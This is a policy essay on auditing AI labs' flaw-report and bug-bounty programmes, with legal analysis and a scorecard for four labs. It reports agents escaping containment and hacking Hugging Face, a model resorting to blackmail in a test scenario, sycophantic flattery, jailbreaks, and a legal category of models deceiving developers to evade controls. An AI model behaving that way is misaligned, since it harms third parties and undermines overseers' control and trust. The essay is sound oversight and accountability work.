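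Suppose five patients separately report the same bad advice about painkillers. The lab accepts the first report and closes the other four as duplicates, so its published count rises by one. Readers can't tell from the count that five people came across the flaw without looking for it, which is a reason to rate it as more serious. They also can't tell whether the first report is still open. If it is, the lab closed the other four as duplicates of a problem it knows about but hasn't fixed.

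For rejected reports, the files should include the number of attempts the triage team made, since a few tries can easily miss an intermittent flaw. Where staff disagreed about severity, the files should show who lowered the rating, when and why. A downgrade the day before a launch deserves more scrutiny than one that followed a clinician's review. If the lab decided not to fix a flaw, the files should name whoever accepted the risk.

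Linking a report to a change in the model is probably the hardest part. The best evidence would be a training example, filter rule or test case that carries the report's reference number and is dated after the report.

A lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much a company's records can add to outside testing. California sued the company in November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody could have found that number by testing OpenAI's public products. However, these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the claims.

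Internal records can also have gaps. The broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. An auditor who read only OpenAI's files during those days would probably have found nothing about a break-in.

### Designing an audit

The auditor first needs a complete list of reports, taken directly from the bounty platform, mailboxes and forms rather than from a spreadsheet prepared by the team under audit. To look for omissions, the auditor can ask some reporters what they sent and check whether those reports are on the list. The lab should freeze the list before the auditor draws a random sample.

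Suppose the list has 2,000 reports from one year, excluding duplicates, and the lab accepted 200 of them. A simple random sample of 200 would include only about 20 accepted reports, too few to judge the fixes. Separate random samples of 100 accepted and 150 rejected reports would be better. If the auditor finds that 6 of the 150 rejected reports (4%) were valid, the lab probably rejected about 72 valid reports in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 150. Assuming all 200 acceptances were correct, the lab recognised about 74% of the valid reports it received (200 out of 272), which can't be calculated from its acceptance rate alone.

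Even if all 150 rejections were correct, the true error rate could still be about 2%, or 36 valid reports among the 1,800 rejected. Reports marked as duplicates need their own small sample to check that each involves the same weakness as the earlier report.

The auditor then traces each sampled report from receipt to outcome. If a ticket is marked "fixed", the auditor should confirm this by finding the change, checking its date, and testing the reported case and some unseen variants. A change that cites the report is good evidence that the report had an effect. A later change that addresses the same weakness without citing the report is weaker evidence, and a change that staff had already planned is hardly evidence.

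Outside experts should rate the severity of each report again without seeing the lab's rating, the payment or what happened later. Knowing that a flaw hurt someone would tempt them to rate it higher. Clinicians often disagree about whether advice is safe, so each report needs at least two raters, and a single disagreement with the lab means much less than a consistent pattern of higher or lower ratings. If the outside experts rated 30 reports higher than the lab did and 10 lower, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in 450 audits.

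An auditor can check the lab's account by interviewing people who reported flaws. The auditor can ask when they got a reply, whether it gave a reason, and whether they agree that the flaw is gone. The lab would have to release participants from their NDAs for these interviews. The auditor, not the lab, should choose whom to invite, and should include people whose reports the lab rejected. The auditor should also publish the response rate, because people with a grievance may be more willing to talk.

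If the lab agrees beforehand, the auditor can also submit test reports from ordinary accounts. Triage staff would know that such tests happen but not when. Some reports could describe real flaws the auditor has found, and others could contain a deliberate mistake, such as a failure rate that doesn't match the attached log. The auditor would return any reward and immediately tell a named manager about anything dangerous, so that the test doesn't delay a fix. If staff handled 14 of 20 test reports correctly, the 95% interval for their true success rate would be about 46% to 88%, so a batch that small could reveal a broken process but not show which of two decent ones is better.

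Most of the cost is expert time. If two experts each spend an hour on each of the 250 sampled reports, that comes to 500 hours, or about three months' work for one person.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a different kind of audit, but some of its terms would work well for auditing a bug bounty. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and payment must not depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted ones, but the developer may require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The audit report must describe its methods and any conflicts of interest.

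### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, the main AI safety laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois mostly concern serious incidents and whether companies follow their own safety plans. None clearly requires a lab to investigate an ordinary report of a bad output, answer it or publish the outcome.

| Rules | Status | Ordinary flaw reports | Deadline for serious incidents | Outside audit |
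|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026; signing the Code is optional | Bounties are one suggested way to monitor models | 2 to 15 days under the Code | No general audit of report handling |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer must publish a way to contact it | 15 days | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Amended version starts 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | Not required |
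| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Same as California; audited only if the lab's framework covers them | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 |

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that could cause large-scale harm. Measure 3.5 of its safety chapter requires signatories to monitor their models after release and to consider a list of example methods, including bug bounties, user feedback and anonymous reporting channels. A lab could consider a bounty, decide against it and still comply. Providers can also show that they comply with the AI Act without following the Code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

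The same measure gives independent evaluators much better terms than the labs' bounties do. Signatories must normally give an adequate number of them free access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators legally or technically, which presumably rules out account bans, and they usually can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But labs choose these evaluators from applicants, so a patient who reports bad advice doesn't get these terms.

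Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, signatories have 10 days to tell the EU's AI Office if a model's involvement led to a death, and 15 days if it led to serious harm to someone's health. They must later supply an analysis of the root cause and any connected patterns from their monitoring, including near misses. Earlier reports of the same bad advice could therefore become part of the official record. Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years, but these incident reports go to the authorities, not the public. Article 55 of the AI Act imposes the underlying duty, so it doesn't depend on signing the Code. Article 73 has separate incident-reporting rules for high-risk AI systems.

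The American definitions are much narrower. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
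- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Bad medical advice wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk even if it hurt hundreds of people, because the definition covers only autonomous cyberattacks or serious crimes, escape from human control, and help with weapons of mass destruction.

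A state emergency official told a hearing in August that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under this definition, according to the news site Mission Local. About 700 agents had joined the attack, and the public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an automated monitor, treats the event as an incident. Arnold and Llerena, in an article first published by Lawfare, argue that the case shows the need for better rules on sharing information.

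New York's law uses the same four categories. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor signed amendments in March and that they take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred.

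Illinois goes further on audits. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement begins a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers will have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and pay an independent auditor each year to check that they comply with it and with the law's related publication rules. They must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature passed a similar requirement but later dropped it.

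An Illinois auditor could examine a bounty if the lab had written it into its framework. For example, if the lab had promised in the framework to investigate every outside report of a biological jailbreak within a week, the auditor could check whether it did. This gives labs some reason to promise less. The audit would probably not cover complaints about ordinary medical advice, because the framework concerns catastrophic risks.

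The California and Illinois laws already include a better way to handle reports, but only for some employees. Large developers must let staff who work on critical safety incidents report serious concerns anonymously, and must send them monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. Outside reporters have no such rights. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, but California requires officials to review only developers' reports.

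Lawsuits under older laws may reveal more. California sued OpenAI for public nuisance and under a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges that the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At least eight other states are suing the company over harms that include dangerous medical advice. If those cases reach discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, the states could ask how OpenAI handled complaints about such advice, though much of the answer might stay sealed.

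### Sharing reports and keeping dated copies

A lab's account is easier to check when someone else has the same reports. FLARE-AI, a form that Longpre and colleagues built, lets a reporter send one report to several recipients. They fill in at least six fields and choose from dozens of developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators, with suggestions based on the affected model. The software then sends a machine-readable report through the recipients' automated systems or official email addresses. Someone who found the same dangerous medical advice in four companies' chatbots could report it to all four with one form.

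FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. This protects reporters and avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal, but nobody can later use FLARE-AI to check how many reports a lab received. Labs and reporters use it voluntarily, and sending a report through it doesn't satisfy a legal duty to notify a regulator. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a tool for coordination rather than compliance, though some recipients may forward reports to the authorities.

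Incident databases keep public records, mostly of harm that has already attracted attention. The AI Incident Database entry on the Hugging Face break-in collects news articles, including a later one reporting that the agent had also compromised a customer of another company, Modal Labs. Readers can see how the known damage grew after OpenAI's first announcement. They wouldn't find a report about a model's medical answer that a lab quietly rejected unless the reporter had also submitted it to the database. A coordination body such as CERT/CC would be a better place to send confidential copies, because it already handles unpublished flaws that affect several companies.

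A third party could time-stamp reports without seeing them, which would let outsiders check some of a lab's claims. The reporter would compute a digital fingerprint of the report, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and the third party would record the fingerprint and the date. The lab would then return a signed receipt with the same fingerprint. The receipt is needed because the time stamp alone proves only that the report existed by that date, not that the lab received it. Reporters should add some random text to the file before computing the fingerprint, so that nobody can identify a short report by computing the fingerprints of likely guesses.

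The lab could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its whole report log each month so that an auditor could tell whether someone had altered or deleted an old entry. This check would miss reports the lab never logged, but an auditor could find those using the reporters' receipts.

With this system, outsiders could catch a lab that claimed it received 50 reports when 80 people held receipts, or that claimed it learned of a flaw in June when it had signed for the report in March. They still couldn't tell whether the lab was right to reject a report or whether its fix worked. The copies would also be a skewed sample, since professional researchers are much more likely than patients to use such a service. A lab could avoid the scrutiny by refusing to sign receipts, unless a law or a bounty platform required them.

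### What a lab can publish safely

Labs have good reasons to keep individual reports private. Someone could use a biological jailbreak to cause harm, and a report about a medical answer may include a patient's conversation. Internal logs can reveal how a filter works or what a company plans to release. Staff may write less down if they expect strangers to read it, which would make later audits less useful. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from public records requests partly because releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

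These reasons are much weaker for totals. A lab could publish a table like this once a year for each kind of output flaw. The numbers here are invented and describe reports of advice that endangers users:

| Figure | Number |
|---|---:|
| Reports received | 400 |
| Closed as duplicates | 120 |
| Closed as out of scope | 60 |
| Closed as not reproducible | 90 |
| Closed as behaviour the policy allows | 50 |
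| Accepted as valid | 80 |
| Valid reports: mitigated | 44 |
| Valid reports: lab declined to fix | 10 |
| Valid reports: still open | 26 |
| Valid reports that added a permanent test | 25 |
| Severity ratings changed after an appeal | 9 |
| Mitigated flaws retested on the next model | 40 |
| Retested flaws that had returned | 6 |

Nobody could reconstruct a patient's conversation or a jailbreak from these totals, but a reader could use them to ask useful questions. The lab accepted fewer reports than it failed to reproduce, so it should also publish how many times it typically tried to reproduce a report. Fifteen per cent of the retested flaws came back, and fewer than a third of the valid reports led to a permanent test. An auditor could check the totals against the sample.

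If a lab's published figures show that only one person reported a certain kind of flaw, a colleague might guess who it was. The lab could print "fewer than five" instead, but it would sometimes have to hide a second number too, so that readers couldn't work out the first by subtraction. For biological jailbreaks, even a count of open reports might encourage attackers to keep looking, so the lab could combine several categories and delay publishing the figures by a year.

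State reports won't fill this gap. From January 2027, California will publish yearly figures on critical safety incidents, but it will anonymise and combine them, so readers may not be able to tell which lab had which incident. The figures may also include very few incidents if other cases fall below the threshold, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

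## Building a scorecard and applying it to real programmes

Comparing labs requires combining published rules, the labs' own test results, a few outside retests and some news reports. The scorecard proposed here sorts this evidence under ten criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. Five cover the programme a lab offers to people who report output flaws, and five cover what the lab learns from reports.

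The scorecard totals the bounty and what the lab learns separately because a lab can do well on one and badly on the other. A lab could pay generously for reports and then block only the exact wording in each report. It could also learn a lot without a bounty, as OpenAI did when feedback on GPT-4o's flattery led it to add tests for sycophancy. Even *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, which argues for larger bounties, suggests that labs study whether their programmes help, because the difference may be negligible.

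### The ten criteria

These are the levels for the programme half:

| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of outputs | No channel accepts output flaws | Accepts them unpaid, or pays for one kind | Pays for two or more kinds | Pays for at least five of the eight kinds, including dangerous advice, bias or false statements |
| Openness | No published rules or contact | Selected participants only, or just a contact address | Anyone may take part under published rules | Also publishes dated rule changes and examples of accepted and rejected reports |
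| Legal protection | No promise not to sue | Promise covers only software testing | Promise covers model testing | Also promises not to ban good-faith testers |
| Proof and payment | Pays nothing for output flaws | Publishes a maximum and keeps the rest to its discretion | Publishes amounts for each kind of flaw | Also states the success rate it requires at each severity, the number of attempts, and its reasons for each decision |
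| Publication rights | Secrecy continues after a fix | Secrecy until the lab agrees, with no target date | Secrecy until the lab agrees, with a target date | Reporter decides after a fixed period or reasonable notice, leaving out dangerous details |

The eight kinds of flaw are those in the earlier coverage table. Payment for security vulnerabilities doesn't count, so OpenAI gets no credit here for its security bounty, which Help Net Security reports now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding.

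A lab can't promise legal protection for everything. If an image model produces sexual material involving children, possessing the evidence may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found guidance on this in only one of the 12 reporting forms they compared, though Google's bounty points researchers to a separate channel for illegal content. A lab can earn a 3 for legal protection without covering such material, but it should tell reporters where to report it.

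The learning half needs different evidence:

| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response record | Evidence that reports routinely go unanswered | States a target for replying, or publishes a count of rewards | Publishes how many reports it received and acted on | Publishes the share of valid reports it fixed within set periods, counting those still open |
| Documented changes | Evidence that valid reports led to no change | Announces a change without details, or gives only totals | Names a change and the outside reports or testing behind it | Also changes the test, policy or decision that let the flaw through, and publishes evidence of using the new one |
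| Results on variants | Retest finds the behaviour still common after an announced fix | Lab says variants have become rarer or harder to find, without failure rates | Lab publishes lower failure rates on variants | Outsider confirms this on unseen variants, with a baseline and harmless look-alikes |
| Recurrence in later models | Test finds the old behaviour still common in a later model | Lab says it keeps old cases in its tests | Published results find the old case rare in a later model | Outsider also finds new variants rare in that model |
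| Outside verification | Lab turns down a request for an outside check | Outsiders who know the work endorse the lab's account | Outsiders working with the lab publish their own measurements | Independent auditor checks a random sample of reports and publishes the result |

A lab can score 1 on most of these criteria with a statement alone, but it needs published results or named changes to score higher. Outside verification counts only if the lab cooperates, because otherwise xAI would gain points from the Reuters retest of Grok.

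### Rules of evidence

Every score needs the date of its evidence. In late March 2026, DIGIT counted two rewards for OpenAI's safety bounty. Later that spring there were six, so an undated count would soon have misled people.

The criteria also need a version number. Wan and colleagues substantially revised their transparency indicators for 2025, and the average company's score fell from 58 to about 41 out of 100. They interpret this as a real decline in openness, but some of the fall may come from the new questions and from adding less open companies, such as xAI, which scored 14. The Future of Life Institute made a smaller change when it renamed *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) a year later to refer to "system" vulnerabilities, although the definition still focused on model behaviour.

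Sources also need to be ranked. A retest or audit is better evidence of whether a model has improved than the lab's own statement, which is better evidence than a press report. The lab's current rules are the best source for a programme's terms, because people submitting reports have to follow them.

Even careful secondary sources make mistakes about bounty terms. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recorded Anthropic's terms on model access as "not specified", although Anthropic's help page had offered participants free access in March. For OpenAI, the institute listed only the biology bounty and called it public, even though OpenAI selected the participants. It also praised Meta's bounties on catastrophic risks, although its own evidence sheet still described a programme restricted to privacy and security issues.

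An account by a lab's business partner should rank no higher than the lab's own statement. For example, HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* is useful on the February 2025 test of Anthropic's classifiers, but HackerOne was Anthropic's partner in that test.

Before publishing, the scorer should send each lab its draft scores and allow perhaps two weeks for corrections, backed by evidence others can read. This can favour labs with staff to spare. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports and engaged more with the index. The scorer should therefore make every lab the same offer and mark each score that changed as a result. None of the four labs scored below has had this chance, so their scores are provisional.

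### Unknown is different from zero

A rater who has read the complete rules can score a missing term as zero, because a reporter can't rely on a promise the lab hasn't made. If the rules are private, or the question is what the lab does with reports, the rater marks missing evidence as "unknown". A zero in the learning half of the scorecard requires evidence that something went wrong.

Of the 264 AI vendors they studied, Piao and colleagues classified 115 as silent on AI issues and 103 as restrictive, meaning they reject AI reports or have no reporting channel. Scoring silence as zero would treat the two groups alike, although a silent vendor might accept a good report. The Future of Life Institute seems to have become more careful about this. In 2025 it wrote "None" in DeepSeek's entry for bounties, and in 2026 it wrote that it had identified no public programme, which leaves open the possibility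 of a private one.

Suppose a lab has 14 of 30 points based on what is known, and another 10 points are unknown. This could happen if three criteria are completely unknown and the evidence on a fourth establishes level 2 but can't rule out level 3. The lab's true score is then between 14 and 24 points, or 47% to 80%.

The scorecard gives a range because a single number would hide how much is unknown. Counting the 10 unknown points as zero gives 14 out of 30, or 47%, which assumes the worst. Leaving them out gives 14 out of 20, or 70%, which assumes that the lab does as well where its work can't be seen as where it can.

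### Scores for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

The table applies the criteria as of early December 2026, with the date of the main evidence in brackets. If a lab has several programmes, the first row counts all of them. The other programme rows use the programme that covers the most kinds of output flaw, along with any general policy that applies to it.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
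|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of outputs | 2 (Jul 2026) | 1 (Mar 2026) | 2 (Oct 2025) | 1 (Jun 2026) |
| Openness | 2 (Mar 2026) | 1 (Mar 2026) | 2 (Jun 2026) | 1 (Jun 2026) |
| Legal protection | 2 (Nov 2025) | 1 (2025) | 0 (Feb 2025) | Unknown |
| Proof and payment | 1 (Mar 2026) | 1 (Mar 2026) | 2 (Jun 2026) | 0 (Jun 2026) |
| Publication rights | 2 (Nov 2025) | 0 (Mar 2026) | 3 (Jun 2026) | Unknown |
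| **Programme, out of 15** | **9** | **4** | **9** | **2–8** |
| Response record | 1 (Mar 2026) | 1 (May 2025) | 2 (2024) | Unknown |
| Documented changes | 3 (Apr 2026) | 2 (2026) | 1 (2024) | 1 (Jan 2026) |
| Results on variants | 1 (2025) | 2 (2026) | Unknown | 0 (Jan 2026) |
| Recurrence in later models | 2 (2026) | 2 (2026) | 0 (2026) | Unknown |
| Outside verification | 1 (2025) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
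| **Learning, out of 15** | **8** | **7–10** | **3–9** | **1–10** |
| **Total, out of 30** | **17 (57%)** | **11–14 (37–47%)** | **12–18 (40–60%)** | **3–18 (10–60%)** |

OpenAI and Google tie on the programme half for different reasons. OpenAI extends its safe harbour to model testing, while Google promises no legal protection but lets researchers decide when to publish. Google also publishes reward amounts by product and type of flaw, and multiplies them by 0.8 to 1.2 depending on the report's quality. OpenAI pays for five of the eight kinds of flaw but covers dangerous advice only at its discretion, so it does not reach the top level for range.

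Anthropic scores low because its paid jailbreak programme covers one kind of flaw, admits only selected people and requires them to maintain secrecy even after a flaw is fixed. Its free model access, the best of the published terms, earns no points because none of the ten criteria covers access. A later version of the scorecard might add a criterion for it.

xAI directs reports about model behaviour to a mailbox and pays only for security flaws. In its security file, xAI tells participants that they take part at their own risk and generally limits its liability to them to $200, but the file doesn't settle whether xAI would take legal action against someone testing Grok. The rules on HackerOne may, so legal protection is unknown.

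In the learning half, OpenAI gets full marks for documented changes because it identified that it lacked a sycophancy test and later published results from a new one. It gets 1 for variants because its account of the UK institute's work on jailbreaks omits success rates from before and after the fixes. Anthropic does better on variants because it published falling rates of high-risk flaws for its redesigned classifiers. The UK institute has published tests of Claude, but they don't check how Anthropic handled a particular report, so outside verification remains unknown.

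Three scores in this half are especially debatable, including Anthropic's 1 for its response record and Google's 2. Anthropic's score is based on a public form from May 2025. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the company promised to contact people within seven days if their jailbreak worked. Google's score is based on totals published in 2024, which cover its paid programme but not the thumbs-down button.

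Google scores zero for recurrence because Gemini 3.1 Pro still resorted to blackmail in most runs of the LessWrong retest. The retest used one artificial scenario, and Google may never have received a formal report about it. If a rater marked this criterion unknown instead, Google's learning range would widen to 3–12 and its total to 12–21.

The known evidence also covers only a few kinds of flaw: jailbreaks, flattery, blackmail in a fictional company and sexualised images. Anyone scoring whether the labs learn from reports of dangerous medical advice would have to mark most of the scorecard's learning half "unknown" for all four.

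### Whether the order survives different weights

With every criterion weighted equally, OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic, even if Anthropic gets full marks on the one criterion where its score is unknown. The rest of the order is uncertain, because Google and xAI could each score anywhere from well below OpenAI to just above it.

A reader who cares mainly about whether models improve might count the learning half twice, for a maximum of 45 points:

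| Lab | Equal weights | Learning counted twice |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 57% | 56% |
| Anthropic | 37–47% | 40–53% |
| Google | 40–60% | 33–60% |
| xAI | 10–60% | 9–62% |

OpenAI still finishes ahead of Anthropic, but by only one point, 25 to 24, if Anthropic gets the highest total in its range. Lowering OpenAI's score for documented changes from 3 to 2 would then put Anthropic ahead. If unknowns counted as zero, Google would be ahead of Anthropic under equal weights and behind it when learning counts twice. I wouldn't use the totals to name a winner. The separate scores for programme and learning are more useful, particularly for Anthropic, which has 4 of 15 points for its programme and at least 7 of 15 for learning.

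### Testing whether two raters agree

A second rater should also score the same evidence without seeing the first rater's answers. Both should be able to choose "unknown" as well as the four levels.

Four labs and ten criteria make 40 scores. Suppose the raters agree on 32 of them, or 80%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, because both raters may use certain levels often. If chance alone would produce 20 agreements, or 50%, a standard measure called Cohen's kappa gives:

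κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

The raters achieved 12 of the 20 possible agreements beyond chance. For comparison, two members of Piao and colleagues' team reached a kappa of 0.816 when they independently coded 100 pieces of policy text. Their task was probably easier, since classifying what a policy covers is simpler than judging whether a lab has learned something.

A kappa from only 40 scores is also imprecise. If the scores were independent, the 95% interval around 0.6 would run from roughly 0.35 to 0.85. The real interval is probably wider, because the scores aren't quite independent: one misunderstanding about a lab can affect several of its scores.

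The overall kappa of 0.6 could hide weak agreement in one half of the scorecard. If all eight disagreements fell in the learning half, the raters would agree on every programme score but on only 12 of the 20 learning scores. With the same 50% chance agreement, kappa for the learning half would be 0.2. Readers could then rely on the programme scores but should put little weight on the learning ones.

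Raters are likely to disagree on some scores. One might count OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face break-in as a set of variants and raise the company's score from 1 to 2, while another might consider it too close to the original incident to count. A strict rater could also lower Anthropic's score for documented changes from 2 to 1 because its researchers didn't trace the new classifier design to particular reports.

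The raters should discuss such cases, clarify the wording of the levels and then test the new wording on labs they haven't scored yet. Rescoring the same four labs would mostly measure whether the raters remembered the discussion. They should also publish their original scores, because agreement reached after discussion isn't independent. Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 3 the same as one between 1 and 2, so it is worth listing the differences in scores beside it.

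### Objections

Labs may write their policies to fit the scorecard, since companies do respond to being scored. In reports requested for the Transparency Index in 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators, according to Wan and colleagues. Such gains may not last. AI21 Labs, which develops language models, published its training compute and energy use that year but not in 2025.

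Gaming the score is partly a benefit in the programme half. A lab may promise not to ban good-faith testers just to raise its score, but the testers still have the promise. The dates help catch promises that a lab later drops. Gaming is a bigger problem in the learning half, where a lab could document a few easy fixes and say nothing about the difficult reports. Testing variants the lab hasn't seen makes this harder, and auditing randomly chosen reports would make it harder still, but most scores today are based on cases that somebody chose to publish.

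The scorecard may also penalise small labs, which have less money for bounties and fewer people to answer reports. Piao and colleagues found that 64% of AI vendors had some way to report vulnerabilities, while an earlier study found that 72% of Fortune 100 companies ran bug bounties. Piao and colleagues suggest that many AI vendors are young companies that put growth before security processes. Longpre and colleagues warn that large organisations may find it easier to build systems for receiving machine-readable reports.

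But most of the programme half costs little. A small lab that paid no bounties could still accept every kind of output flaw, publish clear rules with examples, protect testers from lawsuits and bans, and let them publish after 90 days. It would score 1, 3, 3, 0 and 3, a total of 10 out of 15, one more than OpenAI or Google. Answering the reports would still take staff time, and the legal promises might need a lawyer.

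The learning half is less fair to small labs. A lab that gets five reports a year can't publish a meaningful failure rate, and it may be too obscure for anyone to retest its models. The rule on unknowns prevents a low score for this reason alone, but it leaves the lab with a range so wide that it is almost useless. Scorers could compare labs with similar numbers of users, or a public body could pay for the same basic retest of every lab's models. Small labs should still have to fix serious flaws, because a patient who follows bad advice from a small lab's chatbot is harmed just as much as one who follows bad advice from a large lab's.

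The treatment of unknowns raises the problem of secrecy. Counting them as zero would punish a lab that keeps biological jailbreaks private for good reasons. Leaving them out would reward a lab that hides whatever it does badly. Suppose OpenAI withheld the evidence on the four criteria where it scored 1. It would have 13 points from the six remaining criteria:

| Treatment of the four unknowns | OpenAI's score |
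|---|---:|
| Evidence published, as now | 57% |
| Unknowns counted as zero | 43% |
| Unknowns left out | 72% |
| Range | 43–83% |

When a score is a range, a lab that hides bad results can't raise the lower end, but it does raise the upper end and could advertise only that figure. Anyone who quotes a score should therefore quote both ends. The scorer should also record whether each "unknown" is there because nobody has asked, the lab asked for time, or the lab declined to answer. If a lab declines year after year, readers can draw their own conclusions without the scorer having to give a zero that the evidence doesn't support.

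A lab with a real safety reason for secrecy could show the evidence to an independent reviewer, who would publish the lab's score and the reason for it but not the jailbreak. This works only if the lab doesn't choose the reviewer alone, and readers would still have to trust a judgement they can't check.
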